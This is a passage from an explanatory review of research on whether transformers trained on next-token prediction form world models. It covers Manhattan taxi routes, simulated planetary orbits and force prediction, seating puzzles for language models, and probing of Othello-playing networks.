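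Their example is a variant of Connect-4, in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns. In the variant, play continues until the board is full, so the only illegal move is to choose a full column. On a board with 1,000 rows, each column holds between 0 and 1,000 discs. The share of positions with no full column is therefore (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%. Every move is legal in those positions, so a program that picks columns at random scores over 99% without using any information about the board.

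Legal turns are harder to pick by chance in Manhattan, where an untrained network's preferred turn is legal only 3% of the time. But many intersections have the same legal moves. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, sorted 4,516 of the intersections by their legal moves and got only 104 groups. Identifying the right group is enough to choose a legal turn, even though the average group contains 43 intersections.

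### Sequence compression

Two intersections with the same exits still lead to different streets a few turns later. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, applies the same idea to any system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If the system has no redundant states, then for any two states, at least one sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. Vafa and colleagues used this idea to design two tests that compare sequences of moves instead of single moves.

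*Sequence compression* tests whether a network accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same state. Suppose a taxi can reach a corner by going north and then east, or east and then north. If its destination is the same, the legal continuations are identical. After the first route, the network gives north a probability of 0.60 and east 0.39. After the second, it gives north 0.99 and east 0.005. Vafa and colleagues count a turn as accepted if its probability is above a threshold, usually 0.01. The network fails because it accepts east after the first route but not the second. It would still pass the older test, because north is its most probable turn both times and north is legal.

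Formally, let Lᵐ(s) be the set of continuations that the network m accepts after route s, which means that every turn in them is above the threshold. The *boundary* between two routes is the set of continuations that the network accepts after s₁ but not after s₂, each cut off at the first turn where the two disagree:

$$B^m(s_1,s_2)=\{x_1\ldots x_k\in L^m(s_1)\setminus L^m(s_2):\ x_1\ldots x_j\in L^m(s_1)\cap L^m(s_2)\ \text{for all } j<k\}$$

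If both routes lead to the same state, the true boundary is empty. The pair scores 1 if the network's boundary is also empty and 0 if it isn't, and the compression score is the average across pairs. There are too many continuations to check them all, so Vafa and colleagues generate 30 complete continuations after the first route and check every turn in them after the second route.

This test is strict because a single rejected turn fails the pair. If the 30 continuations average 50 turns, there are 1,500 turns to check. A network that rejected one turn in 2,200 at random would fail about half of all pairs.

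### Sequence distinction

*Sequence distinction* tests for the opposite mistake, treating two different states as the same. Suppose one route leads to intersection P and another to intersection Q. Both intersections allow north or east as the next turn, and the network accepts both turns after either route. The table lists every two-turn continuation that is legal from P or that the network accepts after the route to P.

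| Next two turns | Legal from P | Legal from Q | Accepted after the route to P | Accepted after the route to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, north | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| North, east | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| East, north | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| North, west | No | No | Yes | No |
| East, west | No | No | Yes | No |

Two continuations really separate P from Q: north-north and east-north. The network separates them by three: north-north, north-west and east-west. Only one of its three is correct, so its *precision* is 1/3. It finds one of the two real differences, so its *recall* is 1/2. With q₁ and q₂ for the true states, and W for the true map in place of the network, the definitions are

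$$\text{precision}=\frac{|B^m(s_1,s_2)\cap(L^W(q_1)\setminus L^W(q_2))|}{|B^m(s_1,s_2)|}$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B^W(q_1,q_2)\cap(L^m(s_1)\setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B^W(q_1,q_2)|}$$

Vafa and colleagues average both over 1,000 random pairs of states.

### Near-perfect turns, poor compression

| Training data | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
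|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three trained networks score well on the two older measures, which are legal next turns and a probe for the current intersection. The two shortest-path networks score poorly on all the new measures. The random-walk network tells different states apart almost perfectly, but it fails the compression test on half of the pairs of routes that lead to the same state. These failures come from long continuations, since the network scores 100% on compression when the test looks only one turn ahead.

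Some of the low scores for the shortest-path networks come from training on a narrower set of routes than the test uses, rather than from mistakes in prediction. A network that predicts shortest routes perfectly should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, but rejecting that turn lowers its recall score.

The result for random walks also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.0001, the random-walk network scores 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on recall, which is close to a correct map, although Vafa and colleagues conclude that every network is incoherent at every threshold they tried. The shortest-path network scores only 0.36, 0.29 and 0.29 at the same threshold, so the evidence that it is incoherent is much stronger.

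### Flyovers and impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues drew maps of the city implied by the networks' routes. They kept every intersection in its true place and generated routes between 6,400 random pairs of points. Their program drew the real streets for valid routes. When a route included an illegal turn, the program added a false street of up to half a mile, choosing the one that let the route continue for longest.

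In the map from the random-walk network, some streets labelled north-west run east, and others could exist only as flyovers. A network with the right map might also produce false streets if it made a few random errors, so Vafa and colleagues randomly changed turns in correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map from these routes looked much closer to the real Manhattan.

This comparison rules out errors scattered evenly over the city, but not errors concentrated in certain situations. The random pairs of points also produced harder trips than those in training. Beckmann and colleagues found that the paired points were a median of 32 moves apart, whereas the random walks used for training typically started 9 moves from their destination. However, Vafa and colleagues also drew maps from trips like those in training, where over 95% of routes were valid, and these maps looked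 similar.

### Detours

A driver who knows the city can recover from a closed road. To test whether the networks could do the same, Vafa and colleagues forced detours as the networks generated routes. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a route to the destination within the 100-move limit. The table gives the share of routes that were valid to the end.

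| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The fall from 99% to 69% suggests that nearly every detour ruined the route. The average shortest-path route in training has about 38 turns, so with detours at 1% of turns, roughly two-thirds of such routes would contain none, which is close to the 69% that succeeded. When the detour was always the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, the shortest-path network did about as badly, while the random-walk network still completed 51% of routes with three-quarters of its turns replaced.

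All three networks learned by next-token prediction in the same city, so that objective alone can't explain their different results. The coverage of their training data explains them well. A shortest route never contains a wrong turn followed by a recovery. After a detour, the taxi may be at a familiar intersection with a familiar destination, but the sequence of turns that brought it there is unlike anything in training. Random walks contain many wasteful turns and the turns that follow them. Random detours are therefore much less new to a network trained on random walks, and its good score isn't evidence that it would do equally well on some other unfamiliar task.

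The random-walk network also had 39 times as many training tokens as the shortest-path network, and far more parameters. The network trained on noisy shortest paths helps to rule these out as the main causes of its better recovery from detours. It was as large as the random-walk network and trained on more tokens in total (about 8.4 billion over five passes through its data, against 4.7 billion), yet it recovered from detours no better than the shortest-path network. The random walks included three times as many different routes as the noisy shortest paths, which is part of coverage. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports a related pattern in other networks trained on shortest paths. Their ability to recover from disturbances depended heavily on how often turning points occurred in the training data.

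The effect of the objective still depends on the data. A network trained on shortest paths can treat every wasteful turn as impossible with almost no increase in its loss, because such turns never come next. In random walks, any legal turn may come next, so treating one as nearly impossible raises the loss substantially. Next-token prediction therefore encourages a network to learn all the streets only if the training routes use them all.

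### A good map inside the random-walk network

Vafa and colleagues judged the networks only by their behaviour. An illegal turn could occur because a network has the wrong map, or because it has the right map but tracks its position on the map incorrectly. Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk network's activations to find out which explanation was correct.

The researchers averaged the activations at each intersection and used these averages to locate the taxi on new rides. For 99.6% of intersections, this gave the right answer at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network used this information, they changed the activations to encode a position next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network then chose, in at least one trial, the turn that would reach the destination from the false position. To test whether the network represented streets,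 they inserted the signal for an intersection, supplied a legal move, and recorded which intersection's signal grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the correct intersection's signal. The network meets both of Li and colleagues' requirements for a world model, a readable state and an effect on the output, and it also partly represents the effects of actions.

The network makes errors because it stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, where their signals overlap. On unfamiliar routes the signal for the true position gets weaker, and the signal for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. The problem is worst when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such positions make up 0.1% of those on routes like the training routes, but 5.4% of those on the routes used to draw the maps.

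The same weakness affects compression. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. The network's activations gave the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test. When they kept the routes fixed but moved the destination farther away, the continuations became longer and the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. For this network, a low score mainly reflects how often it loses track of its position later on a long, unusual route. Strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move raised the score from 0.524 to 0.691, so weak position signals explain part of the shortfall but perhaps not all of it.

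Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the random-walk network's map is very far from the true street map is therefore too strong, although the network still fails on unfamiliar routes despite having a good map. In the shortest-path networks, however, the same method could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the small network and 17.1% in the large one. These figures fit poorly with Vafa and colleagues' probe, which found the right intersection for over 90% of examples in both. Some of the gap may arise because Beckmann and colleagues count intersections, while the probe's score counts examples and so gives busy intersections more weight.

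### Changing the objective instead of the routes

If the training objective is the reason for the poor map, a different objective should produce a better map from the same routes. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, tried this on the random walks. They kept next-token prediction and added a small second network that predicts the transformer's next final-layer activations from the current ones and the next turn. Training adjusts both networks to make this prediction accurate.

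A transformer can normally look back at every earlier turn, so it doesn't need to keep a running summary of where the taxi is. The added target makes such a summary useful, because the small network can't look back. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction were perfect, the activations after each turn would contain everything in the route so far that matters for predicting the rest. The small network is not needed after training.

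With this method, which Teoh and colleagues call Next-Latent Prediction, compression reached 0.71, compared with 0.50 in Vafa and colleagues' study. The new objective added only 0.06, since an ordinary next-token network under the same conditions scored 0.65. The rest of the rise came from other changes. Teoh and colleagues used a network with fewer parameters, trained it on the data six times instead of once, and tested it only on trips of up to 50 moves. The new objective had a clearer effect on detours. With random detours on 75% of turns, the share of valid routes rose from 85% to 95%. But training the network to predict several future turns at once also reached 95%, with no gain in compression.

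Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, changed the training objective for networks trained on shortest paths, where there was much more room for improvement. They trained the networks to predict up to eight turns ahead and added a penalty that kept the internal predictions close to the activations the network computes on the real route. Compression rose only from 0.108 to 0.143, and the share of valid routes with 1% detours from 69% to 73%. Distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285.

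| Change | Kept the same | Compression before | Compression after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy shortest paths to random walks (Vafa and colleagues) | Network size and objective | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Next-token to multi-token prediction with the extra penalty (Zhong and colleagues) | Shortest-path data | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Next-token to Next-Latent Prediction (Teoh and colleagues) | Random-walk data | 0.65 | 0.71 |
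| Next-token to Next-Latent Prediction (Beckmann and colleagues) | Random-walk data | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The before-and-after comparisons within each row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because the tests differed. Even so, changing the routes had a far larger effect than changing the objective. For taxi routes, this supports the coverage explanation over the objective explanation, and Beckmann and colleagues also call data the most important factor. The objective still matters a little, and some untried objective might do better. The most useful missing experiment would be to train a model on random walks cut down to the size of the shortest-path data, which would separate the effect of the routes' variety from the effect of their number.

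### Seating puzzles for language models

Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to networks trained on the board game Othello and to eight language models of the time. Only the language models had learned from ordinary text. The researchers gave them puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues allow. For example, the clues "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2, C is in seat 3" leave the same single arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either pair.

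GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 had an accuracy of 0.98 and a compression score of 0.25. Vafa and colleagues write that no model's compression exceeds 40%, but their table gives 0.53 for the 110-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5. No model scored above 0.57 on distinction recall.

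These scores are harder to interpret than they appear next to the accuracy figures. The compression test can use clues that allow several arrangements, which makes it harder than working out the only arrangement that fits. A model also failed a puzzle if it gave conflicting verdicts on any one of up to five statements. If GPT-4 had made independent errors on 16% of its verdicts, it would have scored about 0.21 without any systematic confusion about the seats. That error rate is still poor when there are only six possible arrangements, and missing information can't explain it, because the clues contain everything the model needs.

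Nobody appears to have published compression scores on these puzzles for the language models of 2025 or 2026. Results on related tests are mixed. On *RiddleBench* (2025), a collection of reasoning puzzles, all the models tested struggled with seating arrangements. They often placed the first few people correctly, then broke an early clue when placing a later person. The best model scored 69% over the whole benchmark. *FINEREASON* (2025) tested models on intermediate states of Sudoku puzzles and told them not to solve the puzzles by programming. At checking states, GPT-4o scored 52.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 81.0%. Explicit reasoning therefore seems to help models keep track of a puzzle, though developers also train models like o1 with a lot of reinforcement learning.

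## Planetary orbits: accurate predictions without the law of gravity

The taxi networks had to find new routes through a familiar city, but a model can also face a new kind of question about a world it already predicts well. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravity, published in 1687, explained the ellipses and also let people calculate things they couldn't get from Kepler's geometry, such as how hard the sun pulls on a planet.

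*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law of gravity. The researchers trained a transformer on the positions of simulated planets, then fine-tuned it to predict forces. It predicted the positions almost perfectly but the forces badly. Like the taxi networks, it was not trained on text, so the result is only indirect evidence about models that are.

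### Ten million simulated solar systems

Each training sequence describes a different solar system, with up to ten planets and a star of between half and five times the sun's mass. The simulation follows Newton's laws but ignores the planets' tiny pull on one another. It records positions every week or every six months, and a marker at the start of the sequence gives the interval. The training set has 10 million sequences of 1,000 observations each, for a total of 20 billion tokens.

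Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens by dividing each axis of the map into 7,000 bins. Each axis runs from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the Earth's average distance from the sun, so each bin is about 2 million kilometres wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token.

On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. But planets move little between observations, and the study's error figures imply that repeating a planet's last position would already give an R² of about 0.998 within an orbit. The longer forecasts are better evidence of the network's accuracy. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was still about 1,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last known position.

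### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt when several rules fit the same data. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network with a world model should rely on it when learning something new from a few examples, as a physicist would. Their *inductive bias probe* tests this by fine-tuning the network on many small tasks and examining how it extrapolates. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, it doesn't read the network's activations.

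The simplest version uses a counter that moves along a line of five squares. The network receives only the moves, which are left, right or stay. From the first square, "right, stay" and "stay, right" both lead to the second. The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 lists of moves, each paired with the label of the square where it ends. If the network extrapolates from the counter's position, it should give the same label to any two lists that end on the same square.

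The probe computes two scores over 100 such labellings. The first measures how consistently the network gives matching states the same label, and the second measures how well it tells different states apart. Both scores run from 0, for an uninformative model, to 1. A transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its preferred moves were always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network that keeps a running summary of the sequence, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both networks had learned by next-token prediction, so the difference comes from the type of network. Networks trained on the board game Othello also had weak results on the probe.

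Planets need a version for continuous states. The state of a planet and its star consists of six numbers, for their relative position, relative velocity and two masses. The probe then has five steps:

1. Create 100 datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset the output is a weighted sum of the six numbers, with different weights each time.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the trained network on each dataset.
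3. Give all 100 copies the same new orbits and record their predictions.
4. For each pair of inputs, measure how similar the predictions are across the copies.
5. Repeat this with a control program that receives the true state, and compare the results.

For the fourth step, write $\hat m_D(x)$ for the prediction on input x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The similarity of two inputs is

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j)=-\mathbb{E}_D\left[(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j))^2\right]$$

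Suppose three copies predict 2, 7 and 4 for one input and 2, 6 and 4 for another. The mean squared difference is a third, so the similarity is about −0.3. If they predict 8, 1 and 5 for a third input, its similarity to the first is about −24. A network that extrapolates from the state should have high similarity for every pair of inputs where the control program does. The orbit network didn't, and it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

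### Five formulas for one force

Force is a more specific test, because Newton's law gives a single correct answer. For a planet of mass m₁, a star of mass m₂, a distance r and a constant G, the force is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our solar system, giving it the force's direction and relative strength at 1% of the points in each orbit. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, each with one planet and one star. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions each.

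| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant | When distance doubles from 1 to 2 AU around a star like the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1m_2/r^2$ | Falls to a quarter |
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ | Rises by about 26% |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ | No change |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ | No change |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ | Depends on the planet's mass |
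| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ | No change |

The second formula doesn't contain distance, so it gives a planet the same force at 1 AU and at 2 AU. It also hardly depends on mass. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass, so 2.19m₁ is close to zero, its cosine is close to 1, and the formula gives about 0.540 for every planet.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The table is weak evidence for that. According to their appendix, the samples are random draws from one test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If no short formula fits those predictions well, the search could easily return a different poorly fitting formula for each sample. The safer conclusion is that the predictions don't follow any simple law of distance and mass.

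### The control program and the planet's mass

The researchers checked that the task was possible by giving the true state to a simple program that predicts the force at a new point from the two most similar labelled points. Symbolic regression on the program's predictions recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the program received the planet's mass and the network received only positions. The network could hardly infer the mass from these, since a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. A pebble at the Earth's distance from the sun would also take a year to go round. But the force does depend on the planet's mass, which varies 10,000-fold in these simulations, so the missing masses may explain part of the network's failure to predict the strength of the force. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by adding two labelled points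 from every test orbit to the fine-tuning data, but the network then had to remember which orbit had which mass.

Two other results don't have this weakness. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit had length 1, which removes the masses. They also trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with masses from the same range. Both bodies usually move noticeably, so their positions reveal both masses. The search then produced the formula m₁/eʳ. This force falls with distance, but at the wrong rate. It drops to 37% of its value between 1 and 2 AU, and to about one part in 22,000 between 10 and 20 AU. Newton's law gives a quarter in both cases.

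### The same task for general language models

The appendix also has a small test of three language models trained on ordinary text: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vafa and colleagues couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. For each of five simulated solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet, with the true strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the strength at the other 440. The prompt gave the sun's position but called the strengths only "outcomes" and didn't mention force.

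Most of the predictions were poor. Symbolic regression gave simpler formulas than it had for the orbit network, though the researchers suspect this is because they used so few solar systems.

Newton's law is in many textbooks, so these models had the relevant text to learn from. They failed to apply the law to unlabelled numbers, which is a different problem from not having learned it. The test may not isolate this failure to apply the law. In the example prompt that the researchers print, the planet starts 27.0 AU from the sun and ends 25.6 AU away. Joining the known values with straight lines would be nearly as accurate over this narrow range as using the inverse-square law, so a bad answer could come from mishandling a long list of numbers.

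### Neighbouring places, unrelated tokens

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit network's failure to its design, starting with the bins. A planet at x = 1.00 AU is in bin 3,570, and one at 1.02 AU is in bin 3,571. Each bin has its own embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents it in the network. The embeddings start out random, so these neighbours are initially as unrelated as two bins at opposite ends of the map. The training penalty doesn't depend on closeness either. If the right answer is bin 3,570, the network is penalised equally for putting probability on bin 3,571 and for putting the same probability on bin 12.

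The network therefore has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the embeddings of the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, and it recovered the true coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appears as four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't calculate a force that depends on distance unless it can measure distance reliably.

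That argument has a gap because the embeddings are only the network's input, and later layers may contain a better map. A network that forecasts orbits so accurately must distinguish neighbouring bins somewhere, and Liu and colleagues accept that it could store the map in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

To find out what a good map requires, they trained small transformers on sine waves, a one-dimensional substitute for orbits. They varied the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D, and found that

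$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

The left side is the share of the variation in true positions that the probe misses. It stays constant only if $D^{1.15}$ grows in proportion to $V^{1.33}$. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires $2^{1.33/1.15} \approx 2.2$ times as much data. With 10,000 tokens, the formula gives an R² of 0.99 for 128 bins but only 0.87 for 1,024 bins. Reaching 0.99 with 1,024 bins would take about 11 times as much data.

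However, the formula can't explain the orbit network's poor map. It predicts a missing share of about one ten-millionth for 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, but the measured share is 0.14. Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to runs with at most about 100,000 tokens, and in larger runs they found that extra data helped much less. Using fewer bins helped far more, but it makes positions less precise. If 128 bins covered the whole solar system, each would be 0.78 AU wide, and the Earth's orbit would span only four of them.

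### Ellipses from a long history, forces from a short one

The alternative to bins is to give the network coordinates as continuous numbers and train it to minimise the squared distance between the predicted and true positions. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and got worse results than with bins. Liu and colleagues found that when the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies off into space, which is a likely reason for the worse results.

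Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much more robust to such errors. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates beat the best choice of bins for every amount of data tested. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins when there was a lot of data, which fits the earlier result.

Even this network didn't represent force precisely. The information a linear probe could read from its activations depended on the context length, the number of past positions available to the network.

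| Context length | R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | About 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 positions | About 0.9 | About 0.999 |

When the network is given many earlier positions, it seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, and when given only those, the network seems to use something close to Newton's approach.

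Two positions are enough for Newton's method because the step between them gives the velocity. Suppose a planet circles its star at distance 1, in units where the star's pull at that distance is also 1, and its position is recorded every 0.2 units of time. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). At constant velocity it would next reach (1.020, 0.199), but it reaches (0.980, 0.199). The path has bent towards the star by 0.040. Dividing that by 0.2² gives 1, the star's pull.

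The same arithmetic makes the result less surprising. When the time step is short, a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one gives the force. If a network's activations contain the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next, a linear probe will find the force, even if the network never used it to make the prediction. Liu and colleagues don't report repeating the fine-tuning test, so it is unclear whether their network would do better at it.

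Their orbits were also simpler than the original ones, because every star had the same mass. In the original data, the star's mass varies tenfold, and the network can't infer it from two positions. It needs at least a third position to determine how sharply the path bends. A context length of two would therefore not solve the original problem without other information about the star.

### Whether fine-tuning destroys the evidence

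Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, attribute the poor result to the test. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained network's weights fixed and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 test sets from outside the training distribution, the probe's predictions of force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. The correlation was 0.45 for a probe on the raw inputs, and 0.05 when they fine-tuned the whole network to predict force, as Vafa and colleagues had done.

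Fine-tuning changed the network's deeper layers and weakened their record of the planet's speed and distance from the star. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. In their view, the inductive bias probe overwrites the knowledge it is supposed to measure.

The two sets of results are compatible because the network's activations can contain a fair approximation of the force (the linear probe was still off by about 25% on average) even if ordinary fine-tuning fails to use it. Vafa and colleagues chose fine-tuning because people use such networks as starting points for new tasks. The network did fail as a starting point, but that doesn't show that the information was absent before fine-tuning.

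### What survives of the original claim

Accurate prediction of orbits still doesn't guarantee that a network can apply the law of gravity to a new question. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in transformers of almost the same size, which also used 7,000 bins. After fine-tuning on 25 labelled points per orbit, the transformers predicted forces with an average direction score of 0.34, where 1 means exactly the right direction and 0 means a right angle to it. The best of nine designs, which used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its activations for each body would change, reached 0.54. That is still a poor score, since the force always points straight at the star, and it comes from a single pretraining run.

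The claim that the network has only piecemeal heuristics is harder to defend. If the networks Liu and colleagues studied are representative, a transformer with a long context may have a coherent model of orbits in Kepler's terms. When the star's mass is fixed, the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the planet's speed, so with the direction of travel they describe the state as completely as position and velocity do. Such a model would meet Li and colleagues' requirement that the state be readable from the network, but not yet their requirement that the network use it.

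An ellipse predicts a planet's path less well when something disturbs the orbit. If a passing star deflects the planet, a network that fits one curve to the whole history would make errors because it still uses the old positions, while a rule based on the last two positions would adjust almost at once. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model of forces is necessary for situations radically unlike the training data. On ordinary orbits, their long-context networks made the more accurate forecasts.

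These results fit the explanation based on the training objective better than the taxi routes did. Poor coverage is an unlikely cause, given 10 million varied solar systems, and missing content affects only the planet's mass. An ellipse predicts the next position at least as well as a force does, so training doesn't favour the force. But the objective isn't the whole cause, because changing only the context length moved a network from ellipses towards forces. The argument that training on text gives a coarse world model doesn't account for this effect of network design.

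### When nobody knows the law

Some of these fixes need no knowledge of gravity, since nearby positions are similar in almost any physical system and any forecaster should tolerate small errors in its inputs. But Liu and colleagues chose a context length of two because they knew that Newton's equations need only the current position and the one before. They also knew to look for force, and they acknowledge that linear probes work only if the researcher already knows what to look for.

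A researcher who didn't know the law of gravity could try every context length and keep the one with the most accurate forecasts. In these experiments, that would be the long context, which leads the model to fit ellipses instead of learning the law. To find the law, the researcher would need another criterion, such as accuracy on disturbed orbits, and would have to guess which disturbances matter.

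The experiments of Christou and colleagues suggest that guessing the wrong quantity can make forecasts worse. They trained their network to predict both the next token and angular momentum, which measures how fast a planet sweeps round its star, weighted by mass and distance, and stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, adding angular momentum reduced the mean squared error of the forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14. With a similar target that does not stay constant, the error rose to 2.02. However, results varied a lot between runs, and angular momentum gave a lower error than the other target in only three of the five.

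Language models offer another approach, because they can propose laws and test them. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as forces that reverse over time or invisible particles that pull on visible ones. A model chooses where to place test particles, receives noisy records of their paths, and can repeat this over several rounds. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts new paths. The model passes if the program's normalised error is below 10% and a second language model gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 on a rubric written by experts.

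Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the eleven models tested, passed 26% of the worlds with one attempt and 50% with five. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%. Both found some laws that differ from textbook laws, but they consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure, such as extra dimensions or three kinds of particle. These models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their scores are weak evidence about next-token prediction.

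Here too, a model's predictions could improve without its explanations improving. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error, but its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments while its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then adjust the law's parameters. Claude Opus 4.7 continued to improve on both measures with more rounds. Many failures came from doing too few experiments. One model, for example, missed a force that changed over time because it hadn't taken measurements at enough different times.

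## Othello and chess: what networks learn from lists of moves

Several different descriptions of an orbit predict it equally well, so it was hard to say which one a network should have learned. Board games avoid that problem because the rules define the state exactly and a list of moves determines it. The strongest evidence that next-token prediction can produce a world model comes from Othello, although other experiments with the same game are evidence against that claim.

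In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

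### A board inside the network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer only on lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 squares that players can fill had its own token, and the network received no information about the rules, the colours or which squares are neighbours. One version learned from about 112,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. Three of the researchers later proposed the definition of a world model as a readable state that affects the output.

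In games they had not seen, the network trained on random games had an illegal move as its top choice 0.01% of the time, and the network trained on championship games 5.17% of the time. The rate for an untrained network was 93%. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network on random games, leaving out all those that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%. Some of the missing positions can arise from the other openings, so this mainly tested the network on new lists of moves.

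The researchers then trained probes to read the board from the activations. A small two-layer probe misread 1.7% of squares in the random-games network and 9.4% in the championship network, compared with about 25% in an untrained one. Linear probes misread at least 20%. This left some doubt about how much of the board the two-layer probe was computing itself rather than reading from the activations.

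To test whether the network used this board, the researchers chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for it changed to a disc of the other colour. Editing a single layer wasn't enough, because the next layer partly restored the original disc, so they repeated the edit in every later layer. They then compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's top predictions. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones. Without the edit, the average was 2.68.

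Another 1,000 edits, of the kind that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later recommended, created boards that no legal game can reach. The average error on these boards was even lower, at 0.06. The network predicted the right moves for them even though it could not have learned them from its training games, but each board differed by only one disc from a position in a real game.

Editing one square at a time also showed which squares a predicted move depended on. In the random-games network, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense for a network that imitates strategic players.

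### "Mine" and "yours"

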